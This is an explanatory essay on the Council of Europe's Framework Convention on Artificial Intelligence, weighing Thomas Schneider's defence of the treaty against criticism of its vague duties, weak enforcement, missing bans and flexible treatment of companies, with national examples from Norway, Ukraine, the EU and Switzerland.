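# Thomas Schneider's defence of the Council of Europe AI convention against the charge that it is weak

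## What does the AI convention require, and what was Schneider's part in it?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence dates from May 2024 and is the first binding international treaty on AI. Digital rights groups, the EU's data protection supervisor, parliamentarians and legal scholars object that its duties are vague, hard to enforce and too easy for each government to adapt as it likes. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the negotiations, replies that the treaty sets out what states must achieve but lets them decide how, and that only such a text could attract countries outside Europe.

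### A treaty addressed to states

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries are among its 46 member states. Every member has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and a person can take a member state to the European Court of Human Rights for breaching it. The Council drafts treaties, which bind only those that ratify them, whereas the EU makes its own laws, such as the AI Act of 2024, which puts duties directly on companies. Countries on other continents can join some of the Council's treaties. The US policy advocate Marc Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, counted 76 parties to its convention on cybercrime, 30 more than the Council has members.

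A framework convention is a looser kind of treaty. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies, while a framework convention lays down broad principles and leaves each state considerable freedom in how to carry them out. A framework convention's duties fall on governments, and national courts generally do not apply them directly. Someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm generally could not rely on the treaty's article on transparency in court. They would need a national law, new or old, that puts the article into effect.

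David Fairchild, who led Canada's delegation, put this in more everyday terms. In June 2024, at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance, he said that a state needs a cat that catches mice, but can choose the cat's colour and the length of its tail. The remark appears in a machine-generated transcript, Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024).

A preparatory committee put this form forward as one option in a study of December 2020, sixteen months before Schneider became chair. According to Stoyanova, the committee gave three reasons for it: detailed obligations for AI might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. Schneider now makes more or less the second argument.

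### What a Party has to do

A state that signs the convention is a signatory. It becomes a Party, bound by the convention's duties, once it has ratified and the convention is in force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

The Council of Europe (2024) publishes the official text as number 225 in its treaty series. Under Article 1, the convention's purpose is to ensure that activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement, are fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each Party must "adopt or maintain" legislative, administrative or other measures, scaled to the severity and probability of harm. The negotiators also wrote an explanatory report, which Rotenberg reprints. According to the report, "maintain" means that a state whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones.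 Non-binding guidance and court rulings can also count as measures. The report is a guide to interpreting the treaty, but its interpretation is not binding.

Under Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Governments have more choice over how to deal with other companies, and they may leave out activities that protect national security. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. Articles 4 and 5 give states general duties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing human rights obligations and to protect their democratic institutions and public debate.

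Articles 7 to 13 set out the seven principles. Each Party must take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7) and to ensure transparency and oversight suited to the context, including a way to identify AI-generated content (Article 8). It must also ensure accountability and responsibility for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Article 9). Article 10 covers equality and the prohibition of discrimination, and requires Parties to work to overcome existing inequalities. Article 11 protects privacy and personal data. The last two principles are softer. Article 12 has a Party take measures on reliability "as appropriate", and Article 13, on safe innovation, only calls on it to enable supervised environments for developing and testing new systems.

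Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and it turns a family down. If the system can significantly affect human rights, Article 14, in the convention's chapter on remedies, requires measures to document the system and its use, give that information to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", pass it on to the family. That information must be enough for the family to contest the decision, and the family must have an effective possibility of complaining to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural guarantees wherever a system significantly affects human rights, along with a weaker duty to seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. However, Article 14 limits the duty to provide remedies to those that a Party's international obligations already require, and critics have emphasised this limit.

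Article 16 requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, starting before the family applies and continuing throughout a system's life. In the housing case, that would mean looking at who might lose out before launch, monitoring the results afterwards and keeping a record of both. Where appropriate, it would also mean testing the system before first use and hearing from the people whose rights are at stake. The Council of Europe has developed a non-binding method for such assessments, called HUDERIA (human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment). The convention bans no use of AI, but Article 16 requires each Party to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed for uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

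Supervision is mostly national. Article 26 requires every Party to set up or designate at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, and to make sure it has the powers, expertise and resources for the work. The Conference of the Parties (Article 23), a meeting of the states bound by the treaty, can recommend how to interpret and apply the text, consider amendments and help Parties settle disputes amicably. Each Party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that (Article 24). The treaty creates no international body to which the family in the example could complain.

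### From the feasibility study to Vilnius

The preparatory committee, CAHAI, worked from September 2019 to the end of 2021. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), first met in Rome in April 2022, with Schneider in the chair. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) represented international NGOs in the committee. On the opening day, before any draft of the treaty existed, ECNL reported in *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) that civil society groups already thought CAHAI's recommendations fell short of what was needed.

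A first "zero draft" appeared on 30 June 2022, and the negotiations themselves began in January 2023. The committee's terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), had set a deadline of 15 November 2023, but the CAI agreed its draft four months late, at its tenth plenary meeting on 14 March 2024. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted the convention on 17 May. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 in Vilnius, where nine states and the EU signed.

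All 46 member states took part in the negotiations. The European Commission spoke for the EU and, according to its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), wanted the treaty to be consistent with the AI Act and to have international reach. Eleven non-members also took part. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Another 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry attended as observers.

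These observers could not attend the closed drafting group, where government delegates worked on the wording. NGOs and companies could comment and propose amendments only in the plenary meetings. In Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, a profile from the last months of the talks, Schneider defended the arrangement by saying that delegates need surroundings they feel comfortable in if they are to find a compromise. Rotenberg, whose organisation took part as an observer, called the closed drafting a red flag. Stoyanova points out that confidential drafting is normal practice at the Council of Europe. It does make the result harder to judge, because the positions of individual states remain unpublished and outsiders can only guess what concessions they traded.

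### What the chair could and could not do

Schneider is an ambassador and a long-serving official of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, where he runs international relations. He has also held senior roles at the Council of Europe, the OECD and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. He describes himself as an economist, and at EuroDIG he conceded that Mario Hernández Ramos, the law professor who led Spain's delegation, knew the legal side much better than he did. Schneider chaired the CAI from April 2022 to September 2024.

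The chair of such a committee has modest formal powers. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), the Secretary General consults the chair closely on the agenda, and the chair decides the order of votes in case of doubt. The chair cannot impose a text. A committee of the CAI's type votes only on procedure. On substance, it makes unanimous recommendations or, if that proves impossible, a majority recommendation with the dissenting opinions attached. Non-members have no vote, and a proposal from the United States could go to a vote only if a member state sponsored it. Anything the United States obtained therefore depended on the agreement of European governments.

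Schneider described himself to Swissinfo as a moderator and service provider who was not allowed to give his opinion. The news site Euractiv had quoted unnamed sources who accused him and the secretariat of pushing the arguments of the US and other observer countries. He called this unfair and said that every side accused him of neglecting its position. Anonymous complaints from a closed negotiation are weak evidence, but his own recollections support them slightly. At EuroDIG he spoke of hard fights over whether to write a European treaty or a global one, and said that he and the secretariat had been convinced that global reach was important, since most AI systems come from outside the EU. He may not have voiced this view during the talks, but it concerned their central question.

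In a slide deck of November 2024, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Schneider (2024) lists a "global instrument, not just CoE member states" among the features of the framework that the CAI had to produce. The Council of Europe's written terms of reference are narrower. Under them, the CAI was to produce a legal framework that rests on the organisation's own standards and is "conducive to innovation", and to consult widely enough to give "a global view of the subject". Nothing in them requires as many signatures as possible. However, CAHAI had recommended a global reach, and the Committee of Ministers decided to let interested non-European states into the talks. Schneider interpreted his instructions broadly, in a direction the governments had already indicated.

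Hernández Ramos succeeded Schneider as Chair in September 2024, and Schneider stayed on as Vice-Chair. At the start of 2026, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) replaced the CAI. It elected both men to the same posts in April, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg* (2026). The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) make CDNET custodian of the convention until the Conference of the Parties exists, and task it with promoting signatures and ratifications. Schneider therefore now defends the treaty as an officer of the committee responsible for promoting it.

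### "No new rights"

In the same slides, Schneider writes that the treaty's purpose is to make sure that existing levels of protection also apply to the development and use of AI, not to create new substantive rights or to weaken existing rights and protections in any country. The explanatory report describes the purpose in the same way. The treaty also guards against weakening existing protections, since Article 21 preserves the rights people already have and Article 22 lets any Party give more protection than the convention requires.

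Schneider judges the convention by whether it extends existing protections to a new technology. By that standard, the absence of new human rights is not a defect. The duties to document systems, assess risks and set up oversight are still binding on states, and they serve existing rights.

However, Stoyanova shows that the first drafts explicitly gave people affected by AI several rights, including access to the relevant records, review by a human and knowledge that they were interacting with an AI system. These had gone by the draft of July 2023. They are procedural rights, and Schneider's rule concerns substantive ones, so the rule does not explain why they disappeared. Hernández Ramos was franker about the reason at EuroDIG, where he said that some delegations had wanted a specific bill of rights for AI but gave it up because very general principles were the only way to keep certain countries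 on board.

"Existing levels of protection" also differ a good deal between countries. Article 4 measures AI activities against a Party's domestic law and the international law that applies to it. That international law includes the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court's rulings for Norway, but not for Japan or the United States, so the same article can require more of Norway.

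## Are the convention's duties too vague to enforce?

On 11 March 2024, three days before the CAI agreed its draft, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2024) published a warning about the text. The EDPS is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, and it had followed the talks from inside the EU delegation. It accepted that national courts would not apply the treaty directly and that states needed some flexibility to fit it to their legal systems. But it objected that such general and "largely declarative" provisions would inevitably lead countries to apply them differently, and that the treaty would therefore fail to provide legal certainty or a level playing field for those who make and use AI. It also regretted the lack of "red lines", meaning outright bans on uses that carry unacceptable risks.

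ECNL criticised the text that governments adopted. In the first line of *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024), published on 6 June, it mocks the treaty's phrase "seek to ensure". It objects that imprecise wording about states' obligations leaves their legal certainty and enforceability in doubt. In July, ECNL repeated this criticism, expressly of the final text, in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

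Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz raised a related doubt at EuroDIG on 19 June. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he called the convention a great achievement and said that its advantage over UNESCO's ethics code was that it was binding. But he asked what a binding treaty added if states could carry it out through self-regulation by companies. He was right about self-regulation, since the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty lists industry agreements among the measures a state may use. However, a state could not meet every duty that way, because no industry agreement would supply the independent oversight that Article 26 requires.

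### A clear "what" and an open "how"

Schneider was moderating the session and did not answer Benedek directly. Fairchild, the Canadian delegate, replied that half a loaf was better than none and that later protocols could improve the treaty. Schneider took up the criticism only to turn to democracy, asking whether people really wanted the law to oblige states to regulate the media on questions of truth. That is a good reason for caution about disinformation, but it does not explain why a duty concerning, say, benefit decisions should be loose. His real reply came in his closing words, when he said that the convention was general and left a good deal of choice in the "how", "but the what is clear".

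The explanatory report makes nearly the same distinction in legal terms. It calls the duty to protect human rights in Article 4 an obligation of result, which means states may choose how to meet it as long as the result conforms to their human rights obligations. Stoyanova finds this confusing. If the result is that AI harms nobody, no state could achieve it, and human rights law does not demand it. A court would instead ask whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether it could have done something about it, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to. If the result is only that some regulation exists, states can achieve it in very different ways. She infers that the drafters were unsure how demanding the obligations should be, or could not agree. For Article 4, at least, the "what" is less clear than Schneider suggests.

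Schneider also defends general rules by comparing AI with engines. In his slides of November 2024, he says there is no single "engine law". Instead, thousands of technical, legal and social norms cover engines, the machines they drive, the people who operate them and the infrastructure around them, and countries have harmonised some of these norms more than others. In *AI Governance Day*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, he explains that what matters is "the function of the engine, the effect of the tool". A lawnmower engine needs different rules from an aircraft engine, and a language model in a video game would need different rules from one in an asylum office. On this view, the convention is one layer of rules among many. It stays at a high level and does not regulate the technology itself, which Schneider thinks will keep it from going out of date.

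Schneider's comparison of AI with engines explains well why the convention is not a complete code for AI. It is a weaker defence of the wording, because individual rules about engines are often precise, such as a numerical speed limit. Schneider himself notes that people can copy AI, move it and use it anywhere, unlike engines, and this makes differences between national rules more of a problem, as the EDPS feared.

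Rules can be technology-neutral without being vague. Stoyanova compares the treaty with Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention, which includes a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless one's views have been considered. It also provides for supervisory authorities that can issue decisions, impose penalties and take part in legal proceedings. These provisions would apply equally to a simple scoring formula and to the newest AI model.

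Hernández Ramos gave the more convincing explanation, which is political. He told EuroDIG that many governments had no AI law of their own and did not want to accept a binding international one first. It would have been hard to win domestic support for detailed commitments. Fairchild remembered the same problem. He said treaties usually raise existing national rules to the international level, but most countries had no such rules to start from.

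Hernández Ramos also saw some practical merit in general principles. Judges can apply them case by case, and recognising a particular deepfake as misinformation is easier than writing a rule that covers all deepfakes. But judges usually need a national law that puts the convention into effect before they can apply its principles.

### Firm duties and soft verbs

How strictly each article of the convention binds states depends largely on its verb. Under Article 15, states "shall ensure" procedural guarantees, but only "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are told they are dealing with a machine. A state with no procedural guarantees would breach the article, but one whose citizens unknowingly talk to machines could reply that it had tried to ensure they were told, or that the context made a notice inappropriate.

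The explanatory report narrows this down a little. A chatbot on a government website would probably require a notice, but a police operation would not if the notice would defeat it. An earlier draft also provided, where appropriate, for the option of dealing with a human instead. Stoyanova considers the final wording a weakness because people can hardly challenge a system they do not know was involved. Articles 5 and 19, on democratic institutions and public consultation, also use "seek to".

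Article 14 is firmly worded, but its thresholds are loose. Its duties on documentation and information cover only systems that could "significantly affect human rights" and decisions which a system made or "substantially informed". According to the explanatory report, each Party judges what is significant and defines "substantially informed", consistently with human rights law. Stoyanova objects that human rights law generally requires a remedy for small interferences as well as large ones, and that only the strength of the procedure varies with their size. Under Article 14's thresholds, a government could describe its benefits software as a minor aid to human caseworkers and conclude that it owes a rejected applicant very little information about the software.

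Article 26, on national oversight, is firmer. A Party that set up no oversight body, or gave it no staff or powers, would clearly be in breach. But the negotiators weakened this article too. Stoyanova found that the first draft provided for national supervisory authorities whose procedures might lead to a ban on a system. The final text refers only to "mechanisms" and drops the references to supervision. Under the explanatory report, a state may place the oversight function inside a government body if it is functionally independent. The report describes independence from the executive and the legislature but not from companies, which worries Stoyanova because companies can influence technical standards.

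But she does not conclude that general duties are always weaker, and her comparison with the EU's AI Act partly supports Schneider. The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and it treats systems in listed areas, such as asylum, as high-risk by default. A system in a listed area can still escape the label if, for example, it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and the meaning of that phrase is open to dispute. The convention has no high-risk list, so a government cannot avoid its general duties by arguing that a system is not high-risk. However, people can still argue over what "significantly" means in the convention's Article 14.

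Schneider's reply is right about Article 26 and the first half of Article 15, but much less so about duties that only require a state to seek something or that let it set its own threshold. The EDPS's prediction also looks sound, since two governments could read Article 14 quite differently and both credibly argue that they comply.

### Red lines

The EDPS wanted the treaty to prohibit some uses of AI from the outset, an idea that had very broad support in CAHAI, the preparatory committee. As a precedent, it cited the Council of Europe's own convention on biomedicine, which has a protocol prohibiting human cloning.

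According to Stoyanova, the first draft of the AI convention would have banned some systems directly and others only if no other measure could reduce an unacceptable risk. The negotiators had dropped these provisions by the revised draft of January 2023 and have not published their reasons.

A year later, in February 2024, the Italian news agency ANSA reported that the Council of Europe was calling for a global ban on practices ranging from amplifying disinformation to mass surveillance. According to ANSA, Schneider called this the "clear signal" that the new rules would send. ANSA quoted only the words "clear signal" from him, so the talk of a ban may be its paraphrase. Still, readers would have expected prohibitions, and the draft that the EDPS assessed a few weeks later had none.

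The preamble to the final text signals opposition to the use of AI for repression in violation of human rights law, including through arbitrary surveillance and censorship. But a preamble creates no duty by itself. The convention's only binding rule on bans is the duty in Article 16(4) to assess whether a ban is needed.

Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, each Party decides which uses are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and whether to ban them. It should consider a ban only where the risk is unacceptable, and should review any ban so that it can be lifted later. Article 16(4) would therefore not make a government stop scoring citizens on their behaviour if it saw nothing wrong with the practice, although the government's other human rights obligations might. Rotenberg is more favourable, saying that the treaty recognises the need to prohibit certain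 systems. The treaty does oblige governments to consider bans, but it contains no common prohibitions, which the EDPS had asked for, and not even the criteria and examples that the EDPS had sought as a minimum.

### Where a rejected applicant could complain

Even clear duties can go unenforced. When the convention opened for signature, commentators cited in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* said that it lacked enforcement mechanisms. In *Menschenrechtsrisiken in KI-Systemen und der Balanceakt regulatorischer Maßnahmen*, a study published at Saarland University, Woll (2026) writes that the convention has no sanctions and no specific rules on liability, so its effect depends on the institutions of the states that join and on their willingness to act.

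Her point is about enforcement in general. The convention also lacks an individual complaint mechanism, which would let someone harmed by an AI system bring a case against a state before an international court or committee. Article 14 requires only a national complaint procedure.

The family in the earlier example were refused housing benefit by a city that uses AI to decide claims. If they live in Norway and Norway is a Party, they should be able to get enough information to contest the refusal, provided the system meets Article 14's thresholds. They can complain to a competent authority, which may be the oversight body itself. If that fails, they can go to the Norwegian courts and, after exhausting those, apply to the European Court of Human Rights. That court would decide whether Norway had violated the European Convention on Human Rights, for example the right to private life in Article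 8, but it could not find Norway in breach of the AI convention.

Much of this route exists already. Woll describes the case of SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data on people's income, housing, debts and benefits to flag possible welfare fraud. In 2020 a district court in The Hague stopped it, partly because it violated Article 8. The way SyRI reached its results had remained completely opaque. A duty to document such systems and give people usable information could make the next case easier to bring, and is probably the most useful thing the AI convention offers the family. But the explanatory report allows exceptions for public order, security and other important public interests, and a government looking for fraud might well claim one.

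The AI convention could also indirectly affect rulings by the European Court of Human Rights. Stoyanova notes that the court regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, so the AI convention's principles may help it work out what human rights require. When she wrote in 2025, the court had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system. The closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition.

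Suppose instead that the family lives in Canada and Canada has ratified the treaty. They have the same claim to information and to a national complaint, and can then go to the Canadian courts. They cannot go to Strasbourg, because Canada is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts individual complaints against Canada under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but its views do not bind Canada as a Strasbourg judgment binds Norway, and the AI convention does not close this gap.

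Schneider does not appear to have replied publicly to the objection about international complaints. In his slides he mentions only the complaint to competent authorities. Perhaps he would point to global reach, since a right to complain to an international court might have put off countries outside Europe. But the complaint procedure could have been optional. The UN covenant has its procedure in an optional protocol, which states can decline while still joining the covenant. Governments could add something similar to the AI convention, whose preamble allows for further instruments.

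### State reports, the Conference of the Parties and HUDERIA

International supervision therefore falls to the governments. Each Party must report what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from companies, in a format decided by the Conference of the Parties. The Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, so one government with a sustained objection can delay them. The Conference has no fixed timetable for meetings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

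If Norway's report showed that cities kept no records of their benefits systems, the other Parties could discuss this at the Conference, hold a public hearing and recommend a stricter reading of Article 14. According to the explanatory report, such recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith. Another Party could also start a dispute with Norway under Article 29, though governments seldom do this over another country's benefit claimants. The two countries would then have to negotiate or agree on some other peaceful means, since the treaty does not refer disputes to a court.

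Stoyanova observes that Article 23 does not describe the Conference as an oversight body, although recommending how to apply a treaty arguably involves some oversight. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, was more hopeful when it examined the draft, and thought that reporting, peer pressure and a "dynamic interpretation" by the Conference should bring advances over time. That is possible, and general wording would help, because the Conference could recommend stricter readings without amending the treaty. But governments would have to want stricter readings of their own duties.

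HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's impact assessment method, could make up for some of the vagueness. Article 16 requires states to assess risks but does not set out a method. The explanatory report calls for a uniform approach with concrete and objective criteria, yet it also says each state is best placed to make its own regulatory choices. A shared method would let governments make those choices while asking the same questions about risk.

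Fairchild told EuroDIG in 2024 that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, was running the work on a general risk framework, which also covered how to deal with bias. Canada had contributed a case study from its immigration department, which uses many AI systems. If the city had used HUDERIA before introducing its benefits system, the oversight body would have a written assessment to check when the family complained. But HUDERIA is not binding, so a city could ignore it without putting its state in breach, as long as the state had other adequate measures for assessing risks. According to Woll, the original plans included more extensive duties based on HUDERIA, but the final treaty left them out.

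## How much does the convention leave to governments on companies and national security?

The convention applies in full to a city that uses AI to decide benefit claims. Suppose a retail chain ranks applicants for jobs in its own shops with software that marks people down for career gaps, and a woman who took five years off to raise children is rejected automatically. The convention's requirements in her case depend on how her government has chosen to deal with private companies.

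### Opt out or opt in

In early 2024 the negotiators were divided between two options for companies. The EU's option would have applied the treaty's rules to companies as well as public bodies, but let a state opt its companies out of some of them. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), the EU wanted to put a time limit on the opt-outs. The United States wanted the rules to cover only public bodies and those acting for them, unless a state opted its companies in. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, places Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK on the American side.

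The main difference was that a government that did nothing would have had to apply the treaty's rules to the retail chain under the EU's option, but would have had no duty concerning the chain under the American one. An opt-in would also spare states the political embarrassment of declaring which parts of a treaty they will not apply, as they normally must, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023). The EU's option was already a concession, which the Commission put forward to meet American concerns, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*.

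### What the governments agreed

The governments adopted neither option. Article 3(1)(b) of the text published by the Council of Europe requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from companies' AI activities in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. Each Party must declare how it will do this when it signs or ratifies. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to companies (the general duties, the seven principles, the remedies, the risk assessments and the rules on implementation) or take "other appropriate measures".

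Unlike the American option, the convention leaves no Party free to ignore companies. But a Party that chooses other measures need not give the rejected applicant the information and complaint procedure described in Article 14. The EU wanted a time limit on this choice, but the convention sets none. A Party can also amend its declaration at any time, so a new government could withdraw its predecessor's promise to apply the convention fully to companies. A Party may not use either power to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

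When the compromise became known, the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* said it let states "pick and choose" whether to apply the treaty's provisions to the private sector. That is a fair description of the detailed rules, but the basic duty binds every Party.

It is unclear how much the basic duty requires. Babická and Giacomin work for the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation. In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, they object that neither the treaty nor the explanatory report makes clear what "other appropriate measures" can be. The explanatory report gives a little more guidance than they suggest. It explains that addressing a risk means more than acknowledging it, and it mentions administrative and voluntary measures. But this hardly narrows a government's choice. If the retailers'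 trade association adopted a code on fair hiring, the government could present the code as its appropriate measure.

### The "blank check" and the "significant loophole"

Critics warned of this on 5 March 2024, six days before the last round of talks, in AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024). AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights group with offices in Germany and Switzerland, collected signatures with help from ECNL. More than 90 organisations signed, including Reporters Without Borders and the European Broadcasting Union, as did a number of academics. The signatories argued that companies supply most of the AI systems that affect people and often use them too, so a treaty that let states leave companies out would give those companies a "blank check". They asked for rules that covered the public and private sectors equally.

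PACE reached a similar view in its opinion on the finished draft, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which it approved unanimously on 18 April. It warmly welcomed the treaty and accepted that the drafters had to accommodate different legal traditions. But it called the separate approach to companies "a significant loophole" and "far from ideal" for legal certainty. Its best argument was that states already have positive obligations under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which means they must protect people from abuses by private actors as well as refrain from abuses themselves. A treaty that makes protection from companies look optional fits badly with that duty.

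None of the eleven amendments PACE proposed would have changed Article 3(1)(b). Instead, PACE called on all Council of Europe members to declare, when they ratified, that they would apply the treaty in full to companies. It also wanted the Conference of the Parties to review how every Party dealt with its companies. PACE seems to have accepted that governments would not reopen the compromise, and tried to influence how they used it.

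### Schneider's two replies on companies

Schneider had answered this objection in February 2024, in his interview with ANSA. He said the debate was about how far the treaty could legally oblige states to take specific measures on the private sector, and how much it should leave to their discretion. He argued for leaving them some discretion because countries have different traditions of regulating companies and because the treaty, unlike the EU's AI Act, addresses only states.

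The second reason is true but does not answer the objection. The critics asked for a treaty that obliged states to regulate companies, which a treaty addressed to states can do. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds only states, but the Strasbourg court has derived from it the positive obligations that PACE cited.

His point about traditions is better. In many legal systems, constitutional rights bind the government but not a shop or an employer, so a duty to apply human rights principles to companies would be harder to fit into them. But this is mostly an argument about how to regulate companies. The United States, whose constitution mainly restrains government, has banned sex discrimination by private employers since 1964 through an ordinary statute. Different traditions are a good reason to let states choose between a statute, a regulator and a court to protect the rejected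 applicant, but a weaker reason to let them choose whether she can find out why the software turned her down.

### One hiring program under three declarations

The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories and reproduces three private-sector declarations, from Norway, Ukraine and the EU. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to submit theirs.

When Norway signed the convention on 5 September 2024, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. If the retail chain is Norwegian and Norway ratifies, Norway will have to make sure that the chain documents its software, that the woman can get enough information to contest her rejection and that she has somewhere to complain, subject to Article 14's loose thresholds. Norway named no law that would achieve this, so it has committed to the result and left the means open, much as Schneider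 says the treaty should work. Babická and Giacomin found that Norway was the only one of the first ten signatories to make this commitment, and urged the others to follow.

Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025 and chose "other appropriate measures". Its declaration repeats the wording of Article 3(1)(b) almost exactly and names no measures. A Ukrainian applicant could not tell from it whether her government planned a law, a voluntary code or advice to employers. She would still have whatever protection Ukrainian law and the European Convention on Human Rights give her, but the declaration adds nothing definite. The treaty requires each Party to specify "how" it will deal with companies, and Ukraine has apparently taken this to mean only that it must pick one of the two options. Schneider explained the discretion by the variety of traditions "in a global context", but the first state to use it, Ukraine,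 is a member of the Council of Europe.

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do this through the AI Act, though it said other EU law may contribute. This declaration is more informative than Norway's, because anyone can read the Act and see what the retail chain would have to do. But it also makes the commitment depend on a law that the EU can change without asking the other Parties.

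The EU was changing that law at the time. A week before the declaration, its legislators had agreed on amendments that set a new timetable for high-risk systems, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the technology law society SCL. The Council of the EU gave its final approval on 29 June, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, which had been due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into products apply from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

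These changes keep the wording of the EU's promise but postpone much of what would fulfil it. The Act's high-risk rules will not yet protect a woman whom the software rejects in early 2027. She can still rely on EU data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machines, and on the EU's ban on sex discrimination in recruitment. The database lists no ratification besides the EU's, so the convention does not yet bind the EU and the delay does not breach it. If the convention came into force before December 2027, the EU would have to argue that its older laws were enough until then.

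Some of the amendments tighten the rules. From December 2026, the package bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Article 16(4) of the convention only asks Parties to consider bans of this kind. Providers also had until 2 December 2026 to introduce ways of identifying AI-generated content, which matches the convention's Article 8.

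### Switzerland's unfinished plans

Switzerland, Schneider's own country, signed the convention in March 2025 but has not yet declared how it will deal with companies. Its government, the Federal Council, answered questions about this in parliament on 14 May 2025. The questioner asked whether Switzerland had helped to weaken the treaty and whether it now planned to do only the minimum. *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*, on datenrecht.ch, reproduces the exchange.

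The government replied that it had achieved its negotiating aims. It said the wording on companies was meant to accommodate the different ways legal systems protect fundamental rights, particularly outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify. This is close to what Schneider told ANSA. But the government added that these differences mattered for Switzerland too, so the flexible wording also suited the chair's own country. On the minimum required of states, it said they had more room with companies than with public bodies but still had to take appropriate measures. The Swiss rules would mainly affect public bodies, and would hold companies accountable "where necessary" when fundamental rights were potentially affected.

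The convention may require governments to do very little about companies. Thouvenin (2026) argues in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz* that the convention seeks to make AI consistent with fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that in Switzerland fundamental rights do not generally bind private persons. Switzerland would therefore have to apply the convention's requirements to companies in only a few situations. One is where a fundamental right binds companies directly, which he thinks is probably true only of equal pay for men and women. Another is where a company's activities affect how democracy functions, as with the media and large communication platforms.

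On this reading, the convention would require Switzerland to act if the retail chain's software set a woman's pay too low, but not if it refused to shortlist her. That is an odd result for a treaty that requires every Party to address the risks from companies' AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the positive obligations that PACE cited, which bind Switzerland too. Thouvenin suggests that Swiss law go beyond this minimum where that makes sense, for example on the duty to tell people about automated decisions. Swiss law already requires companies to inform people of decisions that a machine makes alone, but this would not help the applicant if a manager glanced at the software's ranking and then rejected her.

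The Swiss justice office takes the broader view that Article 16 has to cover the risks of AI in companies as well as in public administration. It sets this out in background papers prepared for a workshop in October 2025, Bundesamt für Justiz's *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). Switzerland already requires data protection impact assessments, including from companies, where processing personal data carries a high risk. The office concludes that these are not enough for the convention, because they do not apply to systems that process no personal data and the underlying law does not directly cover discrimination, particularly in the private sector. It also admits that companies very rarely consult the data protection commissioner about their assessments, because they can ask their own adviser instead.

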